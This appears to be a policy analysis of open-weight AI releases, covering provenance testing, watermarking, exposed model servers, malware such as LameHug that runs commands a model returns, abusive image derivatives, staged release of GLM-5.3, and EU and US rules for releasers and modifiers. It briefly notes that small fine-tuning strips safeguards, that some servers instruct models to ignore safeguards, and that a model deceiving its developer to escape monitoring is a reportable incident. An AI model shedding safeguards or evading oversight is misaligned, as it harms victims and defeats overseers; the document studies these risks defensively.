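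A developer can also hide a signature in the weights. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) describes one that spreads a code across randomly chosen weights in a layer. After fine-tuning on 1.2 million tokens, fewer than 3% of the code's bits were wrong, whereas an unrelated model would get about half of them wrong. But that is a small amount of fine-tuning, so the result is little evidence of how the signature would hold up under heavier changes.

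Tests of parentage need no preparation, so A can use them for models it has already released. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, send the same prompts to a suspected derivative and its possible parent, and check whether their outputs agree more often than those of the suspected derivative and unrelated models. In tests on more than 600 models, the method found 80–90% of true derivatives. Of the matches it reported, 90–95% were correct, so A would still be wrong about one in every ten to twenty. The largest model tested had only 4 billion weights.

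Casper and colleagues point out that these methods have trouble with merged models and with models trained on another model's answers. Checking whole platforms is also slow, because comparing A's model with every public model on Hugging Face would take more than 3 million tests, and thousands of new models may arrive each day.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* compares such tools to fingerprints in criminal forensics, because both are useful even though people can evade them with some effort. According to the paper, the main obstacle is building the tools into the platforms that distribute models. Like fingerprints, they help once investigators have something to examine. If police seized the gang's server, A could help them identify the model on it, but the test would not have led them to the server.

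### California's standard for hidden disclosures

California's AI Transparency Act, as passed in 2024, required the hidden disclosure in AI-generated images, video and audio to be permanent or "extraordinarily difficult to remove", to the extent technically feasible. The rule doesn't cover text, so the detection rates above apply only by analogy. A could mark the images from its generator in three ways, none of which clearly meets the standard.

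The easiest way to mark an image is to attach a label to its file. Anyone can remove the label by taking a screenshot, and many websites remove these labels automatically when people upload images.

A could instead have its software add an invisible watermark to each finished picture. The original Stable Diffusion code did this as a separate step, which users could turn off by deleting a line or two. Even if such a watermark is hard to remove from a finished picture, it can be easy for users to generate new pictures without it.

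The remaining option is to put the watermark in the weights. Many image generators first produce a compressed representation, which a decoder then turns into a picture. In *The Stable Signature*, Fernandez, Couairon and colleagues (2023) trained the decoder to mark every picture. They could recognise over 90% of marked pictures after cropping them to a tenth of their area, while wrongly flagging fewer than one in a million unmarked pictures.

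This watermark should survive most ordinary fine-tuning, since people who teach a generator a new style usually don't change the decoder. But if an unmarked decoder that fits the same model is available, anyone can swap it in. In *Stable Signature is Unstable*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) also removed the watermark by fine-tuning the decoder, with little loss of quality.

A therefore has to rely on the words "to the extent technically feasible". A regulator could reasonably ask for a watermark in the decoder, because it would label pictures made by people who aren't trying to hide anything. But if "extraordinarily difficult" means difficult for a competent person who has the weights, no releaser can promise a watermark that meets that standard today. A closed developer can at least ensure that every picture leaves its servers with the mark, even if someone later removes it.

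### Reports and the releaser's own service

A can learn from other people's reports about misuse that no technical test would find. The pharmacist who wrote about misread doses reported a fault, and a patient who received a suspicious message could report the gang. But the patient would have to know that a model wrote the message and that the model came from A. Banks, police and security companies are more likely to find this out, so A would do better to keep in regular contact with them than to wait for reports from patients.

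A can also learn about misuse from its paid service. If A sees customers there using the model for a new kind of fraud, people with downloaded copies may be doing the same, and A can publish a warning for banks. It could give its findings to the makers of spam filters too.

The customers A sees may not be typical, though. People who expect A to ban them have good reason to download the model instead, so A probably sees too many beginners and too few professionals on its paid service. Rao and colleagues quote a similar caution from the makers of Clio, Anthropic's tool for summarising how people use its models, that Clio's findings may not apply to other AI systems.

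### Servers that anyone can reach

Without help from the releasers, outsiders have learned a good deal about open-weight models in use. In January 2026, two security research groups, SentinelLABS and Censys, published one of the largest studies. For 293 days they scanned the internet for computers that ran Ollama, a popular program for running open-weight models, and accepted requests from strangers. They found about 175,000 such computers in 130 countries. Roughly 23,000 of them were persistently online and accounted for most of the observations.

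Such a server usually returns a list of its installed models to anyone who requests it, so the researchers could see that versions of Llama, Qwen and Gemma were the most common. Almost half of the servers had models set up to use other software, which makes them more useful to an intruder. At least 201 had instructions telling the model to ignore its safeguards.

These numbers are a better measure of carelessness than of misuse. Most of the owners had probably changed a setting without realising that it made their server reachable from the internet, and the 201 may include researchers and hobbyists. The count also depends heavily on method. In September 2025 Cisco's Talos group used a commercial search engine for internet-connected devices and found just over 1,100 exposed Ollama servers, about a fifth of which had models ready to respond.

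Meta, Alibaba or Google could have run the same scan, since it needed no special access. Each company would have learned which versions of its models people ran and the internet addresses of the servers, but not what anyone used them for. The company could then have asked internet providers to warn the servers' owners. Such a scan would not find clinic D, whose server is offline, or a gang that had set up an ordinary firewall.

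### Malware that uses open-weight models

In July 2025, Ukraine's national cyber response team, CERT-UA, reported that emails sent to government officials contained malware called LameHug. The program sent written requests to Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder and ran the commands the model returned, which collected information from the victim's computer. CERT-UA linked the malware, with moderate confidence, to APT28, a group connected to Russian military intelligence.

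LameHug used a copy of the model that Hugging Face made available online instead of carrying its own. SentinelLABS later counted 284 Hugging Face access keys in samples of the malware. Alibaba couldn't see LameHug's requests to the model, but Hugging Face, or the company running the model for it, could have seen them and could cancel the keys. Although the attackers chose an open-weight model, they used it in a way that left someone able to notice and stop them.

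The next month, the security company ESET found a more worrying design on a site where people upload suspicious files for analysis. It was a ransomware program called PromptLock that used OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b through Ollama. OpenAI had released the model three weeks earlier. Researchers at New York University had built PromptLock as a prototype, and nobody is known to have used it in an attack. But it showed that a criminal could use a model this way without sending requests to OpenAI or a commercial host.

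Professional malware analysts made both discoveries, and both programs contained the name of the model. OpenAI and Alibaba could have searched the same collections of suspicious files for their models' names, which is close to what the EU Code means by monitoring "known malware". That search could not have found a program that someone used a model to write but that did not contain the model's name.

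In November 2025, Google's threat intelligence group described only five malware families that used language models. Two of them, LameHug and PromptLock, relied on open-weight models. More have probably appeared since. But this count leaves out the most common kind of help, in which someone asks a model for advice or code and the finished malware contains no sign of it.

### Derivatives made for abuse

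Image generators provide the clearest evidence of misuse, because people publish the derivatives. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) found almost 35,000 derivatives that imitate particular real people on public model pages, mostly on Civitai. Users had downloaded them nearly 15 million times since late 2022. Women made up 96% of the people depicted, and many of the derivatives were intended for making sexual images. Making a derivative took as few as 20 photographs and 15 minutes on a home computer.

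Stability AI and Black Forest Labs, whose models were the basis for many of the derivatives, could have done this search themselves, because the pages were public and generally named the parent model. The companies could have reported the derivatives to the platform, though they could not delete them. The figure of 15 million, like other download counts, does not measure how many people made abusive images.

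The images themselves are harder to study. In 2023 the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity with legal permission to search for images of child sexual abuse, examined a dark web forum where users had posted 20,254 AI-generated images in a month. Its analysts assessed the 11,108 that seemed most likely to be illegal and judged almost 3,000 to be criminal. According to Casper and colleagues, modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making such material.

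A releaser should not repeat that study, because looking for this material is illegal in many countries. It could support organisations that are allowed to search, mainly by using its knowledge of its own model to help them work out which models produced the images. These organisations often pass cases to the police, who can identify suspects and seize computers.

### Building reporting into downloaded models

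A developer could try to recover some of the missing information by having downloaded copies report back. Weights are only numbers and cannot send anything, so the software that runs them would have to do the reporting. One such program, vLLM, already sends its own developers anonymous statistics by default, such as the type of hardware and the model's design, but it doesn't send prompts. Users can switch this reporting off.

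A could use such statistics to estimate how many people run its model and to see which versions are popular, but not to detect misuse. To detect misuse, A would need to see prompts and answers, or at least have a program on the user's computer that screened them and sent alerts.

The privacy objection to this is strong. Clinic D chose an open-weight model partly to keep patients' records in the building, and an alert that quoted a prompt might contain a diagnosis. Removing names would not always help, since Rao and colleagues cite a warning that the times and details of activity can identify a user. Many organisations would also refuse to send such data to a developer in another country, particularly an American hospital or a European ministry using one of the leading open-weight models, which come from China.

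The gang, meanwhile, could remove the reporting or use other software. Some criminals would surely leave the reporting on, just as the LameHug attackers sent their requests through a company that could have watched them. But once people knew about the reporting, someone would publish a version without it, as people already publish models without safeguards, and even lazy criminals could download that. A would then be collecting sensitive information mostly from people who had done nothing wrong.

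Reporting could also create dangers. A would hold a large collection of private prompts that hackers might steal and governments might demand. D keeps its server offline for security, so adding a network connection for reporting would make it less secure. Compulsory reporting of personal data could put A's open-source exemption in the EU at risk.

Local monitoring avoids most of these problems. D could keep logs on its own server and use software to screen them for signs of misuse and alert its own managers. Anthropic's newer arrangement for business customers works similarly. A could supply the screening software and a form for reporting serious incidents, where D could describe what happened without including patient records. This would help D catch an employee who misused the model, but it would do nothing about the gang.

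## Giving duties to hosting platforms, or releasing to known recipients first

In the LameHug case, Hugging Face could have cut off the attackers, but Alibaba, which trained the model, could not. Lawmakers could therefore give duties to the companies that have accounts and logs. Firm A could also give the model first to people it has identified, and publish the weights later or not at all.

### What each company knows about clinic D

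Partnership on AI's *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain* grew out of a workshop the non-profit held with GitHub in April 2024. It describes four groups: model providers, who release models; model adapters, who modify them; hosting services; and application developers. It treats hosting services that run models for their users as able to monitor use much as an application developer can. A site that only offers files for download can monitor far less. Cloud companies that rent out servers differ from both.

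| Company | What a clinic does there | What the company knows | What it can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosting platform | Downloads C's file | Time and internet address of the download, and a username if the clinic logged in | Remove the file from its site or close the account |
| Inference host | Sends prompts to the host's copy | Account, payment details, and prompts unless the contract forbids keeping them | Filter requests, replace the model or suspend the clinic |
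| Cloud company | Rents a server and runs C's file on it | Account, payment details and the hardware rented, but normally not the prompts | Shut down the server |

Clinic D runs the file on its own server, so only the first row applies to it. The platform may be able to tell that someone at a certain internet address downloaded C's file in March, but it won't know that the address belongs to a clinic or that doctors rely on the result.

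If D used an inference host instead, the host could do nearly everything a closed developer can. When A discovered the misread doses, the host could email every customer who used the model and switch them to a corrected version the same day. Many users of the largest models already rely on hosts because these models need so much memory. GLM-5.3 has 753 billion weights, which take up about 1.5 terabytes at 16 bits each.

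Tse and colleagues expect the cost of running and fine-tuning such models to concentrate misuse among well-resourced attackers. But those attackers can rent servers. Suppose the gang that impersonates clinic D rents one, and a bank reports the internet address that sent the messages. The cloud company can trace the address to an account and shut the server down without knowing that a language model wrote the messages. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed making cloud companies verify their foreign customers' identities. A check like that would make the name on the gang's account more reliable, but it wouldn't reveal what the server was doing.

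Partnership on AI distinguishes reckless use, by people who are misguided or uninformed, from deliberate misuse. Duties on hosts are better suited to reckless use, because a careless clinic has no reason to leave a host that sends it warnings. A gang intent on misuse will look for a host that keeps no logs.

### Licences that single out hosts

Some releasers have begun to use their licences to learn who the big hosts are. Z.ai published GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence but wrote its own licence for GLM-5.3. The new clause, which Brand and Lambert (2026) reproduce in *Latest open artifacts (#24)*, applies to companies that sell access to models and whose revenue, combined with their affiliates', exceeds $10 billion over any twelve months. They must pass Z.ai's security review before using the model commercially. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 requires companies that sell inference or fine-tuning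 to sign a commercial agreement. Either arrangement gives the releaser a contact at the host, who could pass a warning on to customers.

Z.ai's clause is an odd safety measure because it covers the largest cloud companies, which already have security departments, and exempts a five-person host that checks nobody. Z.ai also sells access to GLM-5.3, so it would be reviewing its biggest potential competitors by a method it chooses. *GLM-5.3*, a blog post by the Italian technology company noze, adds that the clause excludes finished products with the model built in and services that only relay requests to other hosts. The smaller GLM-5.3-Flash has no such clause because Z.ai released it under the MIT licence. By 2 September it had 441,348 downloads, compared with 94,403 for the full model.

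### California's rule for hosting platforms

From 1 January 2027, California will prohibit hosting platforms from knowingly making available a generative AI system that lacks the disclosures required by the state's AI Transparency Act. AB 853, the 2025 bill that added the rule, defines a hosting platform as a website or application from which Californians can download a system's source code or weights, whether or not they pay. Hugging Face and Civitai fit that definition, but an inference host that offers no downloads does not.

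Like the Act's other duties, the rule would apply to A's image generator but not to its language model or the copy that D runs.

SB 1000 removed the million-user threshold, a change that TechInformed had reported as pending in August 2026. This greatly widened the rule's reach without the bill needing to mention platforms. Before the change, a platform could probably have hosted a hobbyist's unmarked generator, because the Act didn't require the hobbyist to provide a disclosure. Now the hobbyist must provide one, and a platform must not offer the model if it knows the disclosure is missing. Most image models on a site like Civitai are small derivatives of this kind.

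The word "knowingly" spares platforms from testing every upload, but it leaves unclear whether general knowledge about image models is enough. A platform's engineers know that the weights alone will generally produce unmarked pictures unless the developer has built a watermark into the decoder. An aggressive prosecutor could argue that this counts as knowing. The better reading is that the platform must know this about a particular system, since otherwise it would have to remove nearly every image model it hosts.

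The rule also may not cover low-rank adaptations. Such a file cannot generate a picture without the original model, so it may not count as a "system". Many derivatives that imitate real people are files of this kind.

People will probably make a platform "know" by writing to it, much as copyright owners do. The platform must then either examine a model that earns it nothing or delete it, and some harmless models will be deleted. The Act's provision for daily penalties does not mention hosting platforms, so a platform that responds slowly to one complaint may face only the general penalty of $5,000. The total would be much larger if a court treated every download as a violation.

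### What platforms do now

Platforms already provide access gates and remove some models, mostly at their own discretion, but the releaser decides whether to use a gate. Z.ai left its model ungated, according to Hugging Face's record for *GLM-5.3*. A demonstration page, *GLM-5.3 Cybersecurity Partnership Program*, shows that the tools for a stricter release were available. It copies the application form for Z.ai's security partners into Hugging Face's gate, and a person reviews each request.

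An access form on a model's download page doesn't cover copies elsewhere on the same site. Meta required people to request access to its Llama models on Hugging Face, but Unsloth, which makes fine-tuning software, has hosted converted versions there that anyone can download without filling out a form.

Hosting platforms have taken models down. In June 2022 Hugging Face disabled downloads of GPT-4chan, which its maker had trained on posts from a notoriously abusive forum. In May 2025, under pressure from payment companies, Civitai banned models that depict real people. The ban made abusive models harder to find for people who browsed Civitai, but it did not remove them from circulation. Two months later 404 Media reported that users had moved more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face.

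Partnership on AI suggests that hosting services should enforce rules against models tailored to make sexual images of people without their consent. A moderator can often recognise such a model from its page. Language models that don't refuse requests are harder to judge, because many people want them for harmless reasons.

### Releasing to known recipients first

A developer can avoid depending on platforms by choosing who gets the model. In a gated download, the developer gives the weights to people it approves. With vetted access, selected groups use the model on the developer's servers or in another controlled setting, so the developer doesn't have to hand over the weights. A staged release widens access step by step and can include either method.

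OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages in 2019, publishing four versions of increasing size between February and November. Before releasing the largest, it reported that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. That was useful to know, but how people used the smaller versions was only limited evidence of how they would use the largest.

Thinking Machines set out a fuller sequence in July 2026. The right-hand column below draws out what each stage could teach a developer.

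| Stage | Purpose | What the developer can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Early access for defenders | Find weaknesses and patch systems before the public has the model | Which attacks the model makes easier |
| Fine-tuning by vetted defenders on the developer's servers | Build tools that detect and block misuse | What further training can add |
| Access to the weights for vetted safety researchers | Study failures under controlled conditions | How easily safeguards come off |
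| Monitored access for the public | See patterns of misuse before controls disappear | What ordinary and abusive users try |
| Open weights | Let anyone run, study and change the model | Download counts, public derivatives and reports |

In hosted fine-tuning, customers supply their own data and training methods, but the developer keeps the weights, can monitor use and can revoke access. Thinking Machines accepts that this allows more misuse than selling only a model's answers, though less than publishing the weights. Hosted fine-tuning is the middle stage of the company's proposal, and the company sells such a service, Tinker.

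The company did not put its first models through the whole sequence. It published the weights of Inkling in mid-July and the proposal about two weeks later. Before release, four outside organisations tested Inkling for general misuse, treatment of vulnerable users, weapons and hacking ability, and behaviour such as sabotage. The company considered this testing enough because comparable or stronger models were already available to download. The proposal does not specify what evidence should justify moving to the next stage or stop the process, so a developer could call almost any delay a staged release. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) notes that the company's later models may not be open-weight.

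*Beyond the Binary* would instead sort models into tiers by demonstrated safety. Developers could share capable models under the right conditions but would restrict or withhold them where there were credible threats of misuse. It proposes common standards for these decisions, because one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to open. A model could stay in a restricted tier permanently, in which case its developer would still know much about who deploys it, but only because the model was not released openly.

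### What Z.ai's two weeks could teach it

GLM-5.3 is the clearest recent case. Z.ai launched it on 14 August 2026 but held back the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). It scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, a test of attacks on real software, compared with 24.4% for GLM-5.2 and 78.0% for Anthropic's closed Claude Mythos 5. The delay was longer than for GLM-5.2, whose weights came out three days after subscribers got access, according to Willison's *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM* (2026).

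Selected security partners tested GLM-5.3 in controlled environments. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the model was also available through Z.ai's subscriptions and paid service before the weights came out. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that Z.ai kept sensitive exploit features for vetted partners. Z.ai announced the public download on 28 August, according to IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026). It updated the Hugging Face page on 4 September, which may be why some indexes give that as the release date.

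Z.ai's protections did little once people could download the model. ChinaTechNews' *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) lists systems that screened risky requests, systems that monitored the model's work, and training to refuse malicious tasks. Only the training stays in the weights, and people who modify the model can remove it. Two weeks of watching a protected service could therefore show Z.ai what customers wanted to do, but not how often they would succeed without those protections.

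Outsiders also can't tell what Z.ai learned from its partners. Its model card, *GLM-5.3*, explains the benchmark methods at length but gives no results from the two-week evaluation. Z.ai had announced how long the delay would be and published on schedule. It may have found nothing alarming, but it never said what would make it stop the release, so nobody can check whether a bad result would have changed its decision to publish.

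Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI told Reuters that, as far as he knew, no Chinese developer had publicly given safety as the reason for delaying a release of weights before. He is well placed to know, though his organisation later wrote a risk framework with Z.ai that uses GLM-5.3 as an example. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open models this good at hacking would make attacks considerably worse, but he has a commercial interest because OpenAI sells a competing closed model. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* suggests that the alarm may be exaggerated, because the British and American testing centres found that Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious kind of break-in on 41 ExploitBench tasks. But GLM-5.3 scored 22 points higher than Kimi K3 on that test in Z.ai's own trials, so the centres' finding may not apply to it.

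The two-week delay gave defenders a little time. At launch Z.ai opened a public ledger of 2,436 flaws that its models had found in 269 open-source projects, and offered to scan other projects' code. But security researchers commonly give software makers 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it, so two weeks is short, especially for volunteers.

Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control how people changed or used the model once the weights were public. The model's card soon listed 37 quantized versions and three fine-tuned ones. Z.ai still knew its partners and paying customers, but it had learned nothing in the two weeks about who would run the downloaded copies.

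A developer can also run an early stage of a release without telling users whose model they are testing. TechNode's *Zhipu identifies Ox Alpha as GLM-5.3-Flash and releases model weights* (2026) confirms that Z.ai first offered GLM-5.3-Flash anonymously as "Ox Alpha". Brand and Lambert describe the free trial on OpenRouter and OpenCode mainly as a way to build interest. The trial could still have revealed faults, but a user who found one would not have known which company to tell.

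### What a preview could do for clinic D

Knowledge gained before release is valuable because A can still act on it. Suppose A lets twenty clinics use its model for a month on A's servers. The model misreads 2% of doses written without a leading zero. If the clinics enter 100 such doses, the chance of at least one error is

1 − 0.98^100 ≈ 87%.

With 300 doses it is more than 99%. Someone has to notice the error, but doctors in a trial are likely to be watching for errors. A could then correct the model before B downloads it, and clinic D would benefit even if A didn't know that D exists.

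The preview would not reveal faults that B's fine-tuning or C's compression adds later. If somebody discovers a new fault a year after release, the preview gives A only twenty clinics to write to, and D isn't one of them.

### Whether restricted weights stay restricted

Vetted access on A's own servers is fairly safe from leaks, because partners never hold the file. A gated download is not. If each of n recipients independently has a probability p of passing the weights on, the chance of at least one leak is

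1 − (1 − p)^n.

If p is 1%, the chance is 18% for 20 recipients, 63% for 100 and over 99% for 500. A can choose reliable recipients, but that helps less as the group grows.

Two early cases show how models released only to known recipients can leak. In February 2023 Meta offered its first LLaMA model to researchers who applied for it. About a week later, someone posted a link to the weights on a public forum, and Meta's takedown requests did not stop people copying them. In January 2024 a model from the French developer Mistral appeared on Hugging Face. Mistral's chief executive said that an employee of a customer with early access had leaked it, and that the copy carried a watermark. Giving each recipient a slightly different copy can help a developer find the source of a leak and may discourage leaks, but it doesn't let the developer take back weights that have already leaked.

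Mirrors make removal even harder. Hugging Face has been inaccessible from mainland China since 2023, so people there use ModelScope and unofficial mirrors. A California court could order an American platform to remove a file, but would have trouble enforcing the order against a mirror abroad. People can also share weights privately, which leaves no hosted copy for a platform to remove. Compressed to 4 bits per weight, GLM-5.3 takes up about 377 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive.

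Requiring people to register before downloading a model helps a developer meet a duty to warn much more than a duty to prevent misuse, because the model may leak. After a leak, the developer can still send safety warnings to everyone who registered, and misses only the people who use the leaked copy. But a single public copy is enough to give attackers access to a dangerous model.

### What restrictions cost

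If A gives the weights only to people it approves but uses a permissive licence, the first person it approves can pass them on to anyone. To prevent this, A would have to forbid sharing, and B could no longer publish its medical model. A would also probably lose the EU's open-source exemption.

Small developers would find vetting expensive. If 20,000 people applied and each review took ten minutes, the developer would need about 3,300 hours of work, or two full-time employees for a year. Automatic approval is cheap but lets in anyone who can fill in a form. Hosting platforms could share the cost by checking each user once for all developers, but they would then hold a central record of who downloads which models, and a researcher investigating a government might not want to appear in it.

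Restrictions also affect competition. While the weights are private, the developer is the only seller of access unless it licenses others, and it chooses which security companies get a head start, probably large firms it already knows. A two-week delay does little harm to excluded competitors or to clinic D. A year-long restriction would harm D much more, because D wants to keep patient records on its own server and would have to wait or use an older model.

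## How laws and bills divide duties between releasers and modifiers

Once firm A publishes its weights, B and C can change them without asking. Lawmakers therefore have to decide which duties stay with A and which pass to the people who modify its model. They have tried four approaches, which differ in what A must know about the people downstream.

| Approach | Example | What the releaser must know about later users |
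|---|---|---|
| Exempt open releases | The EU's exemption from some documentation duties | Nothing |
| Apply the same duties to open and closed models | California's SB 53 | Nothing before release, and afterwards only the incidents it learns of |
| Adapt the duty to open release | California's SB 1000, which lets a developer send a notice instead of ending a licence | Who the licensee is, if it learns that one has broken the rules |
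| Pass the duty to the modifier | The EU's compute threshold and Colorado's rule on changed uses | Nothing, but the regulator has to find the modifier |

Many laws combine these approaches. The EU exempts many open models, applies its ordinary duties to the most capable ones, and treats a few modifiers as providers.

### The EU's threshold for modifiers

The EU AI Act does not specify when someone who modifies a general-purpose model becomes its provider. Under the European Commission's guidelines, this happens if the change makes a significant difference to the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rough test, the Commission compares the computing power used for the change with the computing power used to train the original:

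B becomes a provider if compute for B's change > original training compute ÷ 3

If A trained its model with 3 × 10^25 operations, the threshold is 10^25. If B fine-tunes the model with 10^21 operations, it reaches one ten-thousandth of the threshold. A modern graphics processor might perform 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, so B's fine-tuning would take one processor about a month. B would need 10,000 processors to reach the threshold in that time.

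The Commission made the threshold relative because training on a given amount of data takes more computing power for a larger model. People who modify large models would have crossed a fixed threshold more easily. The Commission accepts that few modifications currently reach the one-third threshold, and says the test is mainly meant for the future.

If B doesn't know how much computing power A used and can't estimate it, the Commission sets the threshold at a third of the figure at which the law presumes a model to be general-purpose or to have systemic risk. The threshold is then about 3.3 × 10^24 operations for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 for any other. DeepSeek-V3 took roughly 3.3 × 10^24 operations to train, so its modifiers face a threshold of about 1.1 × 10^24. If nobody could have estimated DeepSeek-V3's training compute, the threshold would have been 33 times lower.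 A developer that keeps its training compute secret can therefore make its modifiers more likely to become providers.

If a modifier crosses the threshold, its documentation, copyright policy and training-data summary cover only what it added. But if the original model has systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified model does too. The modifier must then notify the Commission and take on the same extra duties as A.

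The guidelines also let duties pass to someone who has not modified the model. If A clearly rules out any distribution or use of its model in the EU, a company that builds the model into a product and sells it there becomes the model's provider. That company would have to summarise training data it has never seen. A could avoid its EU duties by adding a sentence to its licence, but it would also give up its lawful users in the EU.

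### What the threshold misses

The amount of computing power someone uses to change a model is a poor measure of how dangerous the change is. Suppose 51 harmful examples, which were enough to strip the safeguards from Llama models, would also do for A's model, which uses 100 billion weights for each token. If each example has 500 tokens and the model sees it ten times, the fine-tuning takes about

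6 × 10^11 × 255,000 ≈ 1.5 × 10^17 operations,

which is less than one sixty-millionth of the threshold. Merging two models needs no training at all, so it can never reach the threshold, whatever the merged model can do.

The Commission could still treat someone who removes the safeguards as a provider, because the compute test is only an indicator of whether a change was significant. However, modifiers have no clear warning of when this might happen, and the Commission would first have to find them. It seems unlikely to pursue a hobbyist on this basis.

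Successive changes create a similar gap. If B uses a quarter of the original training compute and C then uses another quarter, together they have used half the original compute, but neither B nor C has used more than a third.

For small changes, the EU's approach therefore leaves A mainly responsible for the risk. If A's model has systemic risk, A must assess and reduce that risk, and it can foresee that people will remove the safeguards. If it doesn't, quite possibly no one in the chain has to assess what B's version can do, at least under the Act's rules for models.

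### Three ways to regulate modifiers

Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, consider what policymakers in the EU and UK could do about this. They define a downstream developer as anyone who modifies another developer's model by fine-tuning it, building software around it or doing something similar. This definition is broader than the EU's compute test because it includes changes that can make a model more capable without altering its weights, such as adding a program that lets it use other software. It excludes those who use a model unmodified, such as clinic D.

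The first option is to regulate modifiers directly. Some modifiers would have to test for new dangerous capabilities or report incidents. This puts the duty on someone who knows what changed, and the releaser doesn't need to know about the modifier. But the modifier may not know enough about the original model to judge the risks. Open weights reduce this problem because the modifier can examine and test the whole model, but may still not know what data the releaser used.

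The number of modifiers is a bigger difficulty. Modifiers upload about 200 new Qwen derivatives to Hugging Face every day, and no regulator could review them all. A regulator could concentrate on the few derivatives that account for nearly all downloads. That would catch a widely used medical model with a serious fault, but not a dangerous version that someone keeps private.

The second option is to make the original developer reduce the risks of later modifications, for example by adding safeguards or limiting what customers can change. For an open-weight model, the developer has to do almost all of this before release. Williams and colleagues warn that such rules could make developers too restrictive, and that a regulator may be unable to intervene directly when the developer's precautions fail.

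The third option is to clarify how existing liability law applies or publish voluntary guidance, without new regulation. This burdens modifiers the least, but it may do too little about serious risks.

Williams and colleagues recommend starting with guidance for everyone and including later modifications in any rules for original developers. They also recommend that governments monitor modifiers and be ready to regulate those who can still raise risk to an unacceptable level. This order is reasonable but would work less well for open weights than for closed models. If a developer sells fine-tuning as a service, a regulator that finds the original rules inadequate can have the developer tighten them for all customers. Once people have downloaded a model, new rules on modifiers would reach only those the regulator can identify.

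A narrower way to regulate modifiers is to ban derivative models made for certain purposes. Williams and colleagues cite the British government's plan to criminalise AI models optimised to create child sexual abuse material. Such a law applies because of the derivative's purpose, whether the fine-tuning took 20 minutes or a year, and it places no duty on the developer who released the original model.

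A draft statute by the policy analyst Dean W. Ball goes further than the EU in passing responsibility to modifiers. It treats anyone who fine-tunes a model, or otherwise substantially modifies its weights, as the developer of the new version. B would clearly be the developer of its medical model. C's position is less certain, because compression changes the precision of every stored weight but may barely affect the model's behavior. This rule is simpler than the EU's and easier to apply to a public derivative. But it would overwhelm most modifiers if it imposed the full duties of a large developer on them, so its effect depends on which duties apply to small developers.

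### From California's vetoed bill to SB 53

SB 1047, California's first attempt to regulate frontier models, relied more on control. The governor vetoed it in 2024. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, the bill would have required developers to write safety protocols before training, build in a way to shut the model down, and adopt reasonable safeguards with outside audits. It would also have prohibited the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm.

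Legislators had already adapted some of this to open weights. In the final text, the shutdown duty covered only copies that the developer controlled, so A would not have had to switch off D's. Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost above $10 million, would have become the developer of a new covered model. For smaller changes, the original developer would still have had to take reasonable care to prevent derivatives from causing catastrophic harm.

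According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), critics of the bill's compute threshold feared that, unless other measures could be added to it, it might come to cover routine models while missing smaller ones that more efficient training had made dangerous. Later state bills moved away from liability and towards transparency. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds an emerging consensus that developers should publish and follow safety frameworks, documents that explain how they assess and manage severe risks.

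California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, follows that approach. It applies to foundation models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Brookings describes it as relying on transparency and disclosure rather than on control or limits on capability.

### What the state laws ask of a releaser

These laws use "deploy" differently from most of the rules discussed so far. Under SB 53, a developer deploys a model by making it available to others "for use, modification, copying, or combination with other software". A therefore deploys its model when it publishes the weights, and clinic D does not deploy anything by running its copy. The definition excludes access given mainly for developing or evaluating the model, so a trial with a few outside testers might not count.

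Before or when it deploys a new frontier model, a developer must publish a report that includes:

- a way for people to contact the developer;
- the release date;
- the languages the model supports and the kinds of output it produces;
- its intended uses, and any general restrictions on use.

A good model card would contain most of this. Companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework and summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk. None of these duties requires a developer to know who will run the model.

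The framework must cover how the developer protects its unreleased weights from theft. Publishing the weights on purpose does not breach this requirement, since it does not apply to weights that are already public.

SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in certain kinds of incident. These include cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and help with biological or chemical weapons. Because deploying includes making a model available for modification, the better reading is that a large developer must consider foreseeable modifications when it assesses this risk. Otherwise, it could release a model for others to modify and assess only the risk from the unmodified version.

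After release, a developer has 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. A can meet both deadlines without knowing its deployers, because both periods begin when A discovers the incident. The law does not require A to search for incidents as actively as the EU's Code of Practice does.

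One kind of incident occurs when a model deceives its developer to escape the developer's controls or monitoring. This could happen on A's paid service but is unlikely on D's server, where A has no controls or monitoring to escape. The same behaviour could therefore be reportable on A's service but not on D's server.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, follows California's approach but allows only 72 hours for incident reports. In mid-2026, Illinois passed SB 315, which KPMG (2026) describes as based on the California and New York laws and similar in purpose. KPMG suggests that such laws could become a national standard in practice, but notes that federal action may override some of them.

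The state laws do little to regulate modifiers. SB 53 defines a frontier developer by the computing power the developer itself has used or intends to use, so fine-tuning would not make B one.

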